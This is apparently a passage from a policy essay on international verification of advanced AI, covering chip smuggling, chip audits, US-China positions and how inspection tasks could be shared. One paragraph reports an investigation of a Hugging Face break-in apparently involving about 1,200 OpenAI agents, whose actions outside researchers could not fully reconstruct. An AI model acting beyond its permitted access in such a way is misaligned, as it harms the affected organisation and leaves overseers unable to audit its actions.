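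Smuggling is probably a bigger problem than Belfield assumed in 2024, when he called the diversion of chips "relatively small and insignificant". Grunewald and Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many H100s would be enough for more than four training runs of 10²⁶ calculations. The wide range also shows how little outsiders know about the smuggling. A register made now would miss chips that had already disappeared, and governments might have to replace or modify chips in use to add monitoring features.

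Finding out what a chip is doing is harder. Belfield describes a method in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors learn nothing about the content of the work, which protects trade secrets but leaves open the possibility that the chip is just answering customers' questions. Cloud companies could narrow down the possibilities by reporting which customers use large amounts of computing.

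The final step would be to examine the model itself, but an AI inspector has no tool as reliable as a radiation detector. A model that answers difficult biology questions, for example, may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that access alone is not enough. Researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed what about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had done. But according to Perspektif, they covered only a limited period and had too much data to identify everything the agents did. An international inspector would probably have faced the same difficulty.

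On this evidence, an agency could check the declared locations of large registered data centres and get some idea of how they were being used, but it could not rule out a small hidden project or guarantee that a declared model was safe.

### The United States and China

The American government has firmly opposed international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over the technology. The Brussels Times reports that a year later Trump brought together leading technology executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. The United States still planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, where no negotiated text was on the agenda. At home, its politicians were debating compulsory tests.

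China is more welcoming towards international institutions but wants a different kind. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. China presented it mainly as a way to share technology, help developing countries and bring national rules closer together. This resembles the IAEA's work to spread nuclear technology more than its inspections. Many poorer countries may prefer such an offer to an agency focused mainly on the dangers of models they do not build.

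The United States and China have accepted joint statements that nobody checks. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and in November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Verification would go much further. It would require American companies to show their most valuable work to foreign inspectors, and China to reveal how many advanced chips it has and perhaps how it got them.

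The United States and China do have a common interest. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the NPT because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Today neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to use AI to make a biological weapon, or wants to lose control of its own systems. But the NPT let the two superpowers keep their weapons and asked other countries to accept inspection, whereas an AI agreement would have to start with limits on the United States and China themselves.

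Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is more likely. It could test inspection methods among countries that trust each other. But it would be inspecting the countries that worry Washington least, and American companies would object to rules that their Chinese competitors did not have to follow. Scholefield and colleagues argue that their treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. That is probably true of any arrangement that could pause AI development.

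The United States could offer China chip exports in exchange for accepting inspections, though Washington may not save them for that purpose. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue, without asking China to accept inspections.

### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Some supporters of an agency expect governments to act only after a disaster. Scholefield and colleagues fear that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, so they want governments to set up incident reporting early. The events of 2026 partly support this view. The break-in at Hugging Face helped bring about the Call, but the strongest result was a request to explore an institution, and the two leading powers did not sign the Call.

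Nuclear history suggests that a crisis does not guarantee international agreement. After the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, talks on international control failed. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the United States responded by developing a far more powerful one. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, however, the two governments set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. Both had felt the same danger, and they had already been negotiating a test ban for years.

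An AI disaster might not frighten the United States and China equally. If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, Washington might suspect an attack, and Beijing might hide the evidence. Each would then have a stronger reason to speed up its own AI work. Countries can also agree to inspections without a crisis. Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants after relations between them had improved.

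Governments are more likely to respond usefully to an incident if they prepare beforehand. If experts from both countries had already agreed on how to investigate one, leaders could use that method in the first week instead of arguing about it for a year.

### Dividing the work among several bodies

In the nuclear system, the IAEA inspects, a separate group of exporting countries agrees on what to sell, and the Security Council decides on sanctions. AI governance could divide the work similarly, and the table shows one way to do it.

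| Task | Who could do it | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | A UN framework or the network of national institutes | Guterres's proposal and the institutes' joint tests | Agreement on which abilities are too dangerous |
| Evaluating models | National institutes that accept each other's results | Tests, mostly with the developer's permission | A legal right of access in most countries |
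| Inspecting chips and data centres | A small international team | Satellite images, customs records and optional location software | A register of chips and a right to enter |
| Imposing penalties | Governments, through export controls and market rules | American chip controls and the EU's AI Act | An agreed finding that would trigger them |

Evaluation is the easiest part to leave with national bodies. A government is unlikely to let a foreign institute study the inner workings of its leading company's model, so institutes would have to recognise each other's results. Allies are moving in this direction. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain and Norway committed on 12 November 2026 to explore closer work between their AI institutes on testing and the risks of advanced models. The statement creates no legal obligations,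 but it allows Britain, which was not on September's list of signatories, to work closely with a country that led the Call.

American and Chinese institutes would find it much harder to trust each other's results. They could begin by separately testing the same open-weight model and comparing their findings, which would reveal no secrets. The comparable evaluations and common terms that Guterres requested in Bridgetown would help (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). If the institutes could not agree about a model that anyone can download, they would be unlikely to agree about one that only its developer could examine.

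An international team is more useful for data centres, where a country's own inspectors have a reason to overlook a secret national project. The team would only need to count chips and check monitoring equipment, so it would not have to see any company's model. But governments would probably exclude military sites, just as the IAEA's standard agreement lets them exclude nuclear material in some military uses. Unless the agreement covered military data centres, a government could avoid inspection by moving a training run to one.

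Loss of market access could serve as a penalty. According to allAfrica, French president Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Declaration before selling in a market. Such a requirement could affect Google and Meta even if the United States stayed out, but it would have less effect on a developer that did not need foreign customers.

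A divided system could start with whatever governments are ready to accept, and a veto in one body would not stop work in the others. Its main weakness is that no body may be responsible for combining the evidence. Suppose that inspectors cannot find 5,000 registered chips, satellite images show an unexplained new building, and the country's own institute reports no new model. Each body has only part of the evidence, and none can declare a breach. At the IAEA, the Board of Governors makes that decision. The institution proposed in the Call would convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold, and the same meeting could consider missing chips. The institution's members would still need to agree in advance how many votes a finding required and whether the accused country could block it.
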